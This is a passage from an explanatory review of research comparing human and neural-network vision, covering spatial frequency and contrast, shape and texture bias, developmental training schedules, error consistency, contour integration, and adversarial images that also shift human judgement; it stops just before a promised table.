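Web photographs are more varied than a child's surroundings. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues, 2025) analysed head-camera images of eight kinds of object from 87 mealtimes of 14 infants. Each infant saw the same few objects often and other examples only occasionally. *The Augmented Image Prior* (2021) reports that, by a simple measure of visual layout, a toddler's views differ from each other about as much as altered crops of a single photograph of a city, and much less than ImageNet pictures do.

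People receive richer data than models about everything a photograph leaves out. A child sees a cup move, judges its distance with two eyes, feels its weight and turns it over to look at the bottom. A classifier trained on photographs gets none of this. Even head-camera video doesn't fully make up for it. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) points out that people control their bodies to choose what they see, which a network learning from the recording can't do.

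### Resolution and contrast

Vision scientists use spatial frequency to compare how fine visual input is. For a pattern of evenly spaced light and dark stripes, this is the number of light-dark cycles per image or per degree of visual angle. (A little finger at arm's length covers about one degree.) Any picture is a sum of such patterns, with low frequencies carrying broad shapes and high frequencies carrying fine texture and sharp edges. A program can remove the high frequencies, which blurs the picture, or keep only the high frequencies.

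People can see finer detail than most image classifiers receive. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that someone with 20/20 vision can resolve about 450 cycles across an object 15 degrees wide. Each cycle takes at least two pixels, so a picture of the object would have to be at least 900 pixels wide to hold that much detail. A picture 224 pixels wide can hold only 112 cycles. Human sight is this sharp only near the centre of gaze, so a person needs several glances to see all the detail.

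Whether models receive finer detail than people can see in an experiment depends on how large the pictures appear. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) analyses a benchmark in which people saw pictures only 3 degrees wide for 200 milliseconds. At that size, the finest stripes in a 224-pixel picture reach 37 cycles per degree, but the estimate for 20/20 vision implies a limit of 30. The networks therefore received some detail that was too fine for the viewers to see, but only because the pictures were so small.

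Networks do have an advantage in contrast. People notice stripes only if the difference between light and dark exceeds a threshold, which depends on the stripes' spatial frequency. According to *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), people are most sensitive at about 4 to 6 cycles per degree. A network receives the exact brightness of every pixel, so its input includes even a difference of one level out of 256, at any frequency the picture can hold.

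The network may not use that difference, so exact input doesn't automatically give it sharper sight. The same study tested models that take both images and text, and found that most were less sensitive than people to coarse stripes, while some were more sensitive to fine ones. *JLD* (2026) tested a measure of visual difference derived from an image network and found that its sensitivity peaks at coarser stripes than human sensitivity does.

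### What networks do with fine detail

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split CIFAR-10 pictures into a coarse part and a fine part. They present eight pictures that a network classified correctly both from the whole picture and from the fine part alone, which people can barely make out. The network misclassified the coarse part, although it looks almost the same as the original to a person. They chose these examples to illustrate the effect, so the pictures show that it happens but not how often. In such cases, the fine detail acts like a non-robust feature, and removing it is enough to make the network misclassify the picture.

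Wang and colleagues also trained networks on only the coarse part or only the fine part of each picture, then tested them on whole pictures. Networks trained on the coarse part scored 61.7% with the narrowest range of frequencies and 77.1% with the widest. Networks trained on the fine part fitted at least 93.8% of their training pictures, but scored between 9.2% and 20.0% on the test, where guessing gives 10%. These low scores may understate how useful fine detail is, because those networks had never seen the coarse patterns that dominate a whole picture. Still, coarse information was much more useful, and a network trained on whole pictures learned it first.

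### The band of frequencies that people and networks use

Critical band masking shows which frequencies a viewer relies on. Experimenters add noise within a narrow range of frequencies and measure how much it takes to disrupt recognition. If a little noise is enough, the viewer relies on those frequencies.

In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023), Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues gave this test to 14 people and 76 networks. They turned 1,100 ImageNet photographs grey, cut the contrast to a fifth, and added noise in seven bands, each an octave wide (a doubling, such as from 28 to 56 cycles per image). For each band, they found the noise level at which accuracy in choosing among 16 categories fell to 50%. They then fitted a bell curve to these levels and measured its width.

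People relied on a band of spatial frequencies one octave wide, centred near 40 cycles per image. The networks' bands were 2.30 to 5.98 octaves wide and extended to both lower and higher frequencies than the human band. Noise in coarse patterns, as well as fine ones, could therefore disrupt a network without affecting people.

Networks probably use a wider band than people, but the typical difference may be much smaller than the first study suggested. The one-octave figure for people comes from averaging everyone's results before fitting the curve. The supplement to *Spatial frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* shows that fitting a curve to each person separately gives an average of 1.43 octaves. *Size-dependence of object recognition in natural scenes* (Yancy, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) reports about 1.5 octaves in seven viewers. *Characterizing critical bands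 and absolute efficiency of neural networks using ideal observers* (Peiris, Patel and Murray, 2026) reports an average of only about two octaves in 18 networks, though with 1,000 categories instead of 16.

Peiris and colleagues tested whether the networks' wider band was a strength that let them use information people ignore. They compared the networks with ideal observers, programs that make the best possible use of the available information. The ideal observers relied most on the coarsest frequencies and progressively less on finer ones. The networks didn't follow this pattern, so they failed to use some useful information.

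Subramanian and colleagues suggested that narrowing a network's band might make it more robust. The evidence is weak. Networks with narrower bands did have a higher shape bias, but adversarial training, which makes networks more robust to attack, widened the band further. Darvishi Bayazi, Arefin and colleagues (2024), in *When Machines Outshine Humans in Object Recognition, Benchmarking Dilemma*, also found that many newer models outperform people on pictures with this kind of noise.

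*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways. It also refined the band test to correct for networks that struggle with low contrast even before noise is added. Neither the band, nor shape bias, nor reliance on coarse or fine detail could by itself explain how well the networks handled new kinds of images. Networks with a higher shape bias did worse on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

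### Training on what an infant would see

These correlations can't show whether the data causes the differences. To test that, researchers need to change the training images and keep everything else the same.

Infants start out with blurred sight, and see faint contrasts and colours poorly. Lu and colleagues collected measurements of human sight from birth to age 25 and used them to degrade training images to match a given age. The simulated age rises during training, so the network starts with crude images and ends with sharp ones. For each image, the program does three things:

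- It blurs the image. In a picture 224 pixels wide, the blur has a standard deviation of about 9 pixels for someone with 20/600 vision and 0.3 pixels for someone with 20/20 vision.
- It breaks the image into its spatial frequencies and deletes those weaker than a threshold, which falls with age.
- It mixes the colour image with a grey copy, $I_t = (1-S_t)\,I_{\text{grey}} + S_t\,I_{\text{colour}}$, where $S_t$ rises from 0 for a newborn to 1 for an adult.

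Lu and colleagues then tested the networks on full-quality images. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 trained on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories. Adults have a shape bias of about 0.96.

| Training images | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full quality throughout | 0.34 | 63.0% |
| Developmental, settings that favour accuracy | 0.70 | 65.0% |
| Developmental, balanced settings | 0.83 | about 58.7% |

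Settings that favour shape raised the bias to 0.90. How much accuracy is lost therefore depends on how far one pushes the method, and the network gained a large shape bias without losing any. The balanced network was also more robust. Under the strongest version of one standard attack, it kept 39% accuracy, compared with 11% for the ordinary network, and it was about twice as accurate on heavily blurred or noisy pictures.

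Most of the gain in shape bias came from the contrast step, which produced a shape bias of 0.73 on its own. Blur alone, the focus of most earlier work, produced only 0.41. This fits the comparison of inputs, since contrast is where networks receive more than people do. But the two steps are hard to separate completely, because the fine patterns in photographs are usually also the faint ones, so a contrast threshold also removes a lot of fine detail.

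The order of the images also mattered. When Lu and colleagues shuffled the simulated ages, the network was trained on the same mix of degraded images but developed a weaker shape bias. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) reports better robustness from a similar schedule that also keeps video frames in their natural order.

The training objective, as well as poor input, can limit what a young learner picks up. In *Simulating Infant Senses with Age-Tuned Networks*, Mohapatra (2026) simulated a newborn's sight and could read nothing about a toy's position out of a network trained to make predictions. A network trained directly to find the toy in the same degraded images recovered some of this information, with an $R^2$ of 0.57.

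### Data, architecture and training objective

Lu and colleagues changed only the images, so their result is good evidence that data is a cause. The balanced settings raised shape bias in all nine network designs they tried, and with two training methods that use no labels. Architecture can still matter. For example, *Beyond Compression* (2026) cites work arguing that self-attention, the main operation in transformer networks, weakens fine detail from one layer to the next.

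Human-like errors that seem to come from a model's training objective can come from its data instead. Imagen, an image-generating model, made unusually human-like errors, with an error consistency of 0.31, and some researchers attributed this to its having learned to generate. Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen also shrinks its input to 64 × 64 pixels. When they shrank the pictures in the same way for a CLIP model, which learns to match images with captions, its error consistency rose from 0.28 to 0.35. Blurring the pictures instead raised it to 0.37 and halved the remaining gap to the human–human ceiling. They didn't retrain the CLIP model, so part of its difference from people came from detail in the test pictures.

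Removing faint and fine detail from images brings models closer to human performance, but training on more images may do so too. Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, tested 1,038 models on recognising objects from broken outlines, which people do well. Training set size predicted the models' accuracy much better than architecture did. This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because models trained on more images tend to differ in other ways too.

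## Whether models and people make the same mistakes

Error consistency is the usual way to compare the mistakes of two observers. It discounts the agreement they would reach simply because both are accurate. This measure rose when Wolff and colleagues blurred a CLIP model's test pictures.

### Counting shared errors

Xu and colleagues set out the calculation. Suppose one observer gets a share $p_A$ of the pictures right and the other gets a share $p_B$ right. If their errors are unrelated, the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong should be

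$$p_{\text{exp}} = p_A\,p_B + (1-p_A)(1-p_B).$$

Let $p_{\text{obs}}$ be the share on which this actually happens. Error consistency is then

$$\text{EC} = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}.$$

A score of 0 means that the two observers agree no more often than would be expected by chance, given their accuracies. A score of 1 means that they make mistakes on exactly the same pictures, and a negative score means that they tend to make mistakes on different ones.

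For example, if a model has 80% accuracy and a person has 90%, by chance they should agree on $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$ of the pictures. If they actually agree on 85%, their error consistency is $(0.85 - 0.74)/(1 - 0.74) \approx 0.42$. Their score cannot reach 1 because the model makes twice as many errors as the person. Even if the model misses every picture the person misses, they agree on only 90%, for a score of about 0.62.

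Easy photographs make the score unreliable. If two observers each get 96 out of 100 photographs right and share no errors, the score is −0.04. One shared error raises it to 0.22, and two raise it to 0.48, so the result depends on one or two photographs. If each observer gets only half the photographs right, one more shared error raises the score by 0.04.

Very hard pictures are no better, because people start to guess. Xu and colleagues found much lower error consistency between people in the conditions where human accuracy was no better than chance. We can't expect a model to share errors that people don't share with each other, so its score has to be compared with the human–human ceiling. A score of 0.3 between a model and a person is poor if two people score 0.6 with each other, but about as good as possible if two people also score 0.3.

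Error consistency also does not depend on which wrong answer each observer gives. If a person calls a blurred dog a bear and a model calls it a truck, the picture counts as agreement because both are wrong. Xu and colleagues therefore use a second measure, misclassification agreement, which is how often two observers chose the same wrong label for pictures they both got wrong, again corrected for chance. The two measures can give different results. When the experimenters drastically reduced the contrast, people agreed unusually well on which pictures they could recognise, but much less on the wrong labels they gave the others.

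### From texture bias to a benchmark of errors

Two groups published evidence in 2018 that networks and people rely on different parts of a picture. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, proposed that surface texture matters more to convolutional networks than the overall shape of an object, contrary to the common assumption at the time. They tested this with cue-conflict pictures, in which the shape comes from one class and the texture from another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow the shape:

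$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers} + \text{texture answers}}$$

People had a shape bias of about 96%, and an ordinary ResNet-50 had one of about 22%. Training the same architecture on photographs repainted in random artistic styles, which made texture useless for predicting the label, raised its shape bias to about 81%.

Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the research, gave a reason why networks rely on texture in Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*. Far more pixels carry texture than lie on an object's edge, and a network begins by detecting small local features. Since classifying by either texture or shape would fit the labels, a network is likely to learn to use texture, which provides more evidence in each picture.

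We can't predict which ordinary pictures a network will get wrong from its preference for texture alone. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann studied this question in 2020 in *Beyond accuracy*, which introduced error consistency to this field. Convolutional networks of quite different designs shared many errors with each other, but their error consistency with people was little above chance. CORnet-S, a network with feedback loops designed to resemble the primate visual system, behaved much like an ordinary ResNet-50.

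*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with people on pictures distorted in 17 ways. According to Lonnqvist and colleagues' summary, the models trained on the most data made the most human-like errors, while those trained on less data made more idiosyncratic ones. This was a change from the 2020 findings.

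The gap in shape bias narrowed too. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, reported a shape bias of 87% for their largest model, ViT-22B, compared with 96% for people. But shape bias counts only the answers that match a picture's shape or its texture. A model that names the shape in 20 pictures out of 100, the texture in 3 and something else in the other 77 also has a shape bias of 87%.

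### Local shape and whole shape

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) disputed the original finding in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. A cue-conflict picture shows which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict, which may differ from how much it relies on each. They suppressed shape, texture or colour separately and measured how much accuracy fell in both people and networks. They found that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that newer designs and training methods can greatly weaken this reliance.

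That is less of a reversal than it sounds, because the other group from 2018, Baker, Lu and colleagues, had already concluded in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* that networks encode short pieces of edge and how neighbouring pieces relate, but not how these fit together as a whole. In one experiment, they added tiny serrations to the outlines of silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly. This changed every short piece of edge but kept the overall shape. The networks' accuracy fell below chance, while people had no trouble.

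Part of the disagreement is about what counts as texture. Kriegeskorte describes texture as shape at a fine scale, so one experimenter could call the pattern of fur texture and another could call it a mass of small edges. The 2018 and 2025 results are compatible if networks depend heavily on small-scale patterns and people depend more on the whole outline.

Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues compared more than 200 networks with people in an *iScience* study, reported by the Swiss news outlet Südostschweiz in *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026). They altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became solid black silhouettes, and others became patches of texture, such as fur, with no outline. In a third version, many small copies of an object filled the picture, which kept the detail inside each object but destroyed its usual outline. No network reproduced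 the human pattern of results across all conditions. When only the silhouette identified the object, the networks did consistently worse than people.

An outline with gaps is a harder test of whole shape because the viewer has to join the pieces, which psychologists call contour integration. Lonnqvist and colleagues, whose comparison of 1,038 models showed that training set size matters, reduced pictures of everyday objects to fragments placed along the outlines. Fifty people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 12 categories. To test the networks, the researchers either translated a network's usual ImageNet labels into the 12 categories or fitted a new final layer using 120 other fragmented pictures. The table gives approximate accuracies, calculated from the curves they fitted to the results. Guessing gives an accuracy of 8%.

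| Fragments shown, as a share of the maximum | People | Networks with their usual labels | Networks with a new final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 7% | 25% |
| 35% | 52% | 11% | 35% |
| 100% | 83% | 15% | 44% |

With the fewest fragments, the networks with a new final layer did about as well as people, but adding fragments helped people much more. Each added fragment is only another short piece of edge, so most of its value must come from its relation to the others, which the average network used poorly. The networks differed widely, though, and models trained on around five billion images began to approach human accuracy.

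Lonnqvist and colleagues also compared two kinds of fragment: short lines that follow the direction of the outline, and dots, which have no direction. People did better with the lines, and so did the networks, but by a smaller margin. The researchers call this advantage for lines integration bias. Networks with a stronger integration bias recognised more of the fragmented objects, and in a sample of 50 networks, a stronger bias also correlated with higher accuracy on distorted photographs ($r = 0.67$).

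Shape bias and integration bias are different, since a network can classify by shape in a cue-conflict test without being very good at assembling a shape from its parts. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs to increase its shape bias had barely half the integration bias of people. Training a smaller network on fragmented pictures produced a higher shape bias than training on repainted photographs had, but slightly lower accuracy on ordinary colour pictures.

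Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, a later conference summary of the experiment, that the networks scored perfectly on the original colour pictures. Evidently a system can recognise objects without integrating contours. They also asked whether the same might be true of people, who could have separate abilities for recognising objects and contours. If so, the fragment test measures an ability people have but perhaps don't rely on when they look at an ordinary photograph.

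The design of these networks does not rule out contour integration, despite their poor average result. The Kempner Institute's *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step* describes networks without feedback connections that learned to integrate contours when researchers trained them to do it. They learned best when the part of the picture that each unit could respond to grew gradually from layer to layer, and when the training contours curved gently, by about 20 degrees. That is also the most likely curvature in natural images and the one at which people detect contours best. Training on ordinary labels apparently does little to develop this ability unless the network is trained on a great many pictures.

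### Distortions ranked by human difficulty

Studies of distorted pictures often average over mild and severe distortions, although a model could resemble people on one and not the other. It is also hard to say how much blur is equivalent to a given amount of noise. Xu and colleagues put 14 of the 17 kinds of distortion in the 2021 dataset on one scale, according to how much they reduced human accuracy. They converted each accuracy $a$ to $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, which spreads out values close to 100%, and calculated

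$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_d - \bar{l}_{ud}}{s_{ud}},$$

where $\bar{l}_d$ and $\bar{l}_{ud}$ are people's average converted accuracies on distorted and undistorted pictures, and $s_{ud}$ is the standard deviation for undistorted ones. The more negative $\Delta$ is, the harder people found the distortion. A clustering program sorted the conditions into four groups, from nearly normal to unrecognisable, and the researchers compared models with people in the two middle groups.

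They tested 31 models of three kinds: convolutional networks, vision transformers, and vision-language models such as CLIP and BLIP, which learn from pictures paired with text. Each model's score was its agreement with people divided by the agreement between people in the same condition.

| Difficulty for people | Which models' errors were most human-like |
|---|---|
| Moderate | Vision-language models and convolutional networks, ahead of vision transformers |
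| Severe | Vision-language models and vision transformers, ahead of convolutional networks |

Vision transformers were typically more accurate than convolutional networks on undistorted pictures, but their errors on moderately distorted pictures were less like people's. Under severe blur or noise, the convolutional networks' error consistency with people was close to zero. Averaging the results for moderate and severe distortions would hide this change in ranking. Agreement with people on moderately distorted pictures is therefore a poor guide to agreement on more distorted ones.

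Every model fell short of the human–human ceiling overall, so one person's mistake on a distorted picture is better for predicting what another person will do than what any of the models will do. The one partial exception was with moderate distortions, where several models chose the same wrong label as a person nearly as often as another person would, when both got the picture wrong. These models missed different pictures from people, but in the pictures both missed, some of the same cues seem to have misled both.

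The vision-language models' advantage may have little to do with language. Most of the other models were trained only on the standard ImageNet training set, whereas some of the CLIP models were trained on about two billion image-text pairs. The 2021 comparison had already linked more training data to more human-like errors, and Xu and colleagues accept that they can't separate the effects of design and training. The human data are also limited, with only four people in each condition.

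*Hierarchical abstraction drives human-like 3-D shape processing in deep learning models* (Fu, Kellman and Lu, 2026) reports a cleaner test of network design, using three-dimensional objects. Each object, such as a chair or a piano, was a cloud of up to 1,024 points with no outline, shading or texture. People watched each cloud rotate for three seconds and chose one of ten names. The researchers trained two networks on the same objects, including versions with up to 87.5% of the points removed.

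When 20% of the points remained, people named 86.4% of the upright objects correctly. A transformer named 87.1% correctly, but a convolution-based network only 48.6%. The transformer also tended to confuse the same pairs of categories as people did. Across all possible confusions, its error rates correlated with people's at 0.75, more strongly than the other network's. Fu and colleagues removed parts of the transformer to see which ones mattered, and found that most of its advantage came from a step that repeatedly reduces the number of points, so that later layers work with a coarser version of the object.

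This is better evidence for an effect of design than a comparison of ready-made models would be, although the transformer also had about five times as many parameters. But the correlation is a looser standard than error consistency, because two observers could each mistake one cup in ten for a bowl without ever making that mistake about the same cup.

### Whether the comparison is fair

Chaz Firestone (2020) argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that a difference in test results need not reflect a difference in underlying ability. The distinction between performance and competence comes from linguistics, where a tired speaker may garble a sentence despite knowing the grammar. Similarly, a person may fail to report something they saw because no answer option fits it, and a network may fail because its labels don't suit the task. Firestone recommends giving people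 and networks comparable limits, or adapting the task to each so that it tests the same ability.

In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) give examples of how a comparison can make a model seem more or less like people than it is. In one, they trained a ResNet-50 to tell closed outlines from open ones in pictures made of line segments. It did well on pictures like those in its training set, which might have suggested that it perceived closed shapes as people do, but it failed badly on some other kinds of line drawing.

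Another apparent difference between people and networks largely disappeared when the test changed. Earlier researchers had cropped photographs to the smallest piece that people could still recognise, and found that cropping slightly more made human recognition collapse but affected networks much less. However, they had used people's answers to choose those crops. When Funke and colleagues instead used a network's answers to find the smallest crops it could recognise, cropping slightly more made the network's recognition collapse too.

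In the contour experiment, people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise to cut short further processing. The networks had no comparable limit. This put the people at a disadvantage, so it can't explain why they did better. The order of the pictures might have helped them, since they saw the most fragmented versions first and could have learned along the way, so the researchers ran a control experiment with ten new people to check for this. A time limit is more of a problem when researchers compare errors, because people may make different mistakes at a glance than after a long look. The human–human ceiling then applies only to brief viewing.

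A model's errors also depend on the form its answer has to take. In the contour experiment, fitting a new final layer raised the average accuracy with all fragments present from about 15% to 44%. The networks' representations therefore already contained some of the necessary information, and much of the initial failure came from how the networks turned those representations into labels.

Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, faced several of these problems at once. To make cue-conflict pictures, they took 100 computer models of objects in ten categories, covered each model with the texture of another category, and showed it from 12 directions. One set of pictures kept the shading that reveals depth, and the other kept only the outline. They tested 125 students and five networks.

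| | Outline only | With shading |
|---|---|---|
| People, when told to name the shape | 87% | 92% |
| Networks, answers matching the shape | 35% | 46% |
| Networks, answers matching the texture | 27% | 19% |

Cutler and colleagues point out that people knew they should go by shape, while the networks simply classified a picture with two conflicting cues. They argue that this difference can't account for the gap, because even if every texture answer counted as a correct shape answer, the networks would reach only about 62% on the outlines. This answers the simplest version of the objection, but on the remaining 38% of pictures the networks' answers matched neither cue, and something equivalent to an instruction might have improved those answers too.

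The scoring may also have put the networks at a disadvantage. Each network scores 1,000 ImageNet labels, and Cutler and colleagues added up the scores of the labels in each of the ten categories. Eleven labels count towards "fish" but only one towards "mug". A network that gave every label the same score would therefore favour fish over mug by eleven to one, whereas people choosing between ten keys have no such built-in bias.

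Retraining a network is about the closest one can get to instructing it. Cutler and colleagues retrained only the final layer of the best of the five networks, a vision transformer, to classify the shaded pictures by shape. Its accuracy on them rose from 62% to 98%, and it reached 83% on the outlines, close to the human 87%. The earlier layers must already have carried most of the information about shape, but the original final layer gave it too little weight. In Firestone's terms, the gap was more in performance than in competence. However, the test pictures showed the same 100 objects as the training pictures, so the network may partly have learned those particular objects.

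One difference is harder to attribute to the instructions, because it concerns how each group's accuracy changed between conditions. Shading raised people's accuracy from 85% to 94% for objects seen from unusual angles but made no difference for familiar views. The networks gained more from shading in familiar views (12 points) than in unusual ones (8 points). Cutler and colleagues infer that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional form, while networks treat it as another surface pattern. That may be right, but people were already 95% correct on familiar views and had little room to improve.

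The same experiment gives reason not to treat shape bias as a fixed property of a network, because the result depends heavily on how the experimenters make the conflicting pictures. Training on repainted photographs, which had a large effect in 2018, lowered the texture bias of a ResNet-50 on these outlines only from 44% to 42%. Even the ordinary ResNet-50 chose shape more often than texture on them.

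### General-purpose models

Nearly all the models named in these studies are image classifiers or models that match images with text. The main exception is GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2024. Lonnqvist and colleagues included it in the contour experiment. With no extra training, it was almost as accurate as people on the fragmented objects, and far more accurate than every other model tested in this way. The later conference summary states that all networks fell far below people, but it covers the 1,038 networks and doesn't mention GPT-4o.

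We therefore can't assume that current multimodal models fail on broken outlines just because older classifiers do. However, the GPT-4o result measures only accuracy, not whether the model had trouble with the same objects as people. Testing that for GPT-4o or its successors would require comparing their errors with people's on each picture, using enough difficult pictures to make the resulting score reliable.

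## Showing people images built from a model's decision boundary

In most of the tests so far, an experimenter chose how to distort a picture. Researchers can also use the network to synthesise one. A program keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the pixels a little at a time until the network produces a chosen output. The program can start from a photograph or from random static, and the finished image can lie in a part of the input space that contains no photographs. The researchers then ask people what they see.

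### Guessing a network's label for a meaningless picture

Fooling images are patterns that look meaningless to most viewers but that a network confidently assigns to a class. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) tested whether people could guess that class. In one experiment, 200 people saw 48 fooling images, including a golden blob that the network AlexNet had labelled "bagel". For each image, they chose between the network's label and a label taken at random from another image, and they picked the network's label 74% of the time. In each of Zhou and Firestone's eight experiments of this sort, more than 80% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance predicts.

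That way of counting makes the agreement look stronger than it was, as Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) argue in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* When people had 48 labels to choose from, guessing would produce one match in 48 images on average. Anyone with two or more matches therefore counted as agreeing with the network, and so did half of those with exactly one. By this method, 45% of participants would have counted as agreeing even if they had been blindfolded and guessing. Dujmović and colleagues instead calculated the average share of images on which people and the network matched.

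| Task | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling images: network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images: network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images: 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Static-like images: eight to choose from | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects with an altered surface | 59.6% | 50% |

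People still did better than guessing on every task. But none of the 335 people who chose from 48 labels matched the network on even half of the images.

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using crude cues such as colour to rule out labels. For example, the network labelled one image with a bright orange curve "volcano". If the alternatives are random, "volcano" may be the only label that fits. The researchers replaced the random alternatives with "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which fit an orange curve about as well. Over ten images changed this way, agreement with the network fell from 49.8% to 28.5%, where guessing gives 25%. The network had chosen its labels with over 99% confidence from 1,000 options, including all of these alternatives. In another experiment, the researchers generated new static-like images, and people agreed with the networks no more often than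 they would by chance.

Some fooling images share visible features with the class a network assigns them, but usually too few for a person to identify that class. Zhou and Firestone doubt that their participants recognised most of the images. They note that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog. A classifier's output cannot show that difference because it must be one of a fixed set of labels, and participants in the experiments also had to choose a label.

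### Small changes and short glances

Other experiments slightly alter an ordinary photograph. Elsayed and colleagues designed alterations to fool ten networks at once, and gave each network an initial layer that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does. They changed no colour value by more than 32 levels out of 255. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), then bursts of visual noise, and chose between two classes such as "cat" and "dog".

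People made more mistakes on the altered pictures, but any added pattern might make a picture harder to recognise. The researchers therefore also tested an upside-down version of each alteration, which kept its size and general appearance but had almost no effect on networks. People made fewer mistakes with the upside-down version. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants, and estimates the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points.

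In a further control, people chose between two incorrect answers. For example, they might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the targeted class significantly more than half the time, so the alterations pushed them towards a particular answer as well as making the pictures harder to recognise.

Elsayed and colleagues count these answers as mistakes because they keep the unaltered photograph's label as the correct answer, and rely on viewers with unlimited time to confirm that the alteration hasn't changed the true class. They couldn't call the answers mistakes if they defined an adversarial example as a departure from human judgement. They add that the definition can't require the change to be imperceptible either, because a change that makes someone answer "dog" has changed what that person perceives. Since they judge hurried people against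 unhurried ones, researchers would need another way to establish the correct answer to show that unhurried people can be fooled.

Veerabadran and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people to compare two versions of the same photograph, shown side by side with no time limit. For example, one picture of an omelette might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials, the question was which picture looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. People could answer either question while still seeing an omelette in both pictures. The pair stayed the same while the question changed, so a general preference for, say, the sharper picture couldn't explain the results.

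About 390 people took part, and the alterations were limited to 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels out of 255. Even at 2 levels, people chose the predicted picture on 52% of trials, reliably above chance. A network that the researchers had not used to make the alterations chose it on 85.3%. The alterations therefore shift human judgement in the same direction as a network's. The effect on people grew with the size of the alteration, but even at 16 levels they rarely misclassified an individual picture, so the alterations seldom move a picture across a human decision boundary.

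### Changes found with a robust network

Adversarially trained networks can be used to produce much larger effects on people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, measured the size of a change $\delta$ by its length in the input space,

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2},$$

where $i$ runs over the 150,528 values in a picture, each scaled from 0 to 1. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Gaziv and colleagues mostly studied changes of up to 30, a size at which random noise does not usually affect what people recognise. If we spread a change of 30 evenly over the picture, every value moves by about 20 levels out of 255. That is small compared with the distance between photographs, but people can see it.

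The researchers used a ResNet-50 that had been adversarially trained against image changes of size 3 or less. They searched for changes to photographs that would make the network answer wrongly, and showed people each changed image for 200 milliseconds. People then chose from nine animal categories, with no time limit. When the changes had a size of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original photograph. Changes of the same size built from an ordinary ResNet-50 had little effect on people's answers.

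The researchers could also steer people towards a chosen category. When they altered a picture towards "crab", "bird" or another target, people chose the target 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. These rates include a correction for random responses. As a control, the researchers blended the photograph with a real picture from the target category. This changed the photograph by the same amount but barely affected people's answers. Changes made using the adversarially trained network were evidently unusually efficient at altering what people see.

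The effect stayed about the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so a short glance does not explain it. People were still harder to disrupt than the robust networks, and typically needed a change about twice as large. Gaziv and colleagues call the shortcuts between human categories "wormholes". They leave open whether every picture has a wormhole to every category, and they tested mainly one network design.

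This is the best evidence in these studies that a network's decision boundary can be close to a human one. It also implies that a network with perfectly human-like vision would not be robust to changes of this size. It is less clear that anyone was fooled, because if most people now see a crab in a picture that began as a dog, the original label may no longer be correct.

### When the original label no longer fits

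The same doubt applies to robustness scores. A standard benchmark attacks every test image and measures how often the network still gives the original label. This assumes that the attack never changes what the image shows.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, checked that assumption on CIFAR-10. Their best network correctly classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test images under an attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 255. Three people and GPT-4 then tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. The people's average accuracy was 25% lower than on the same images before the attack.

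Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most raters chose the same wrong label as the network, often because the attack had turned the image into a fairly clear picture of another class. The rest were too ambiguous to classify. Removing the invalid images changes the scores as follows.

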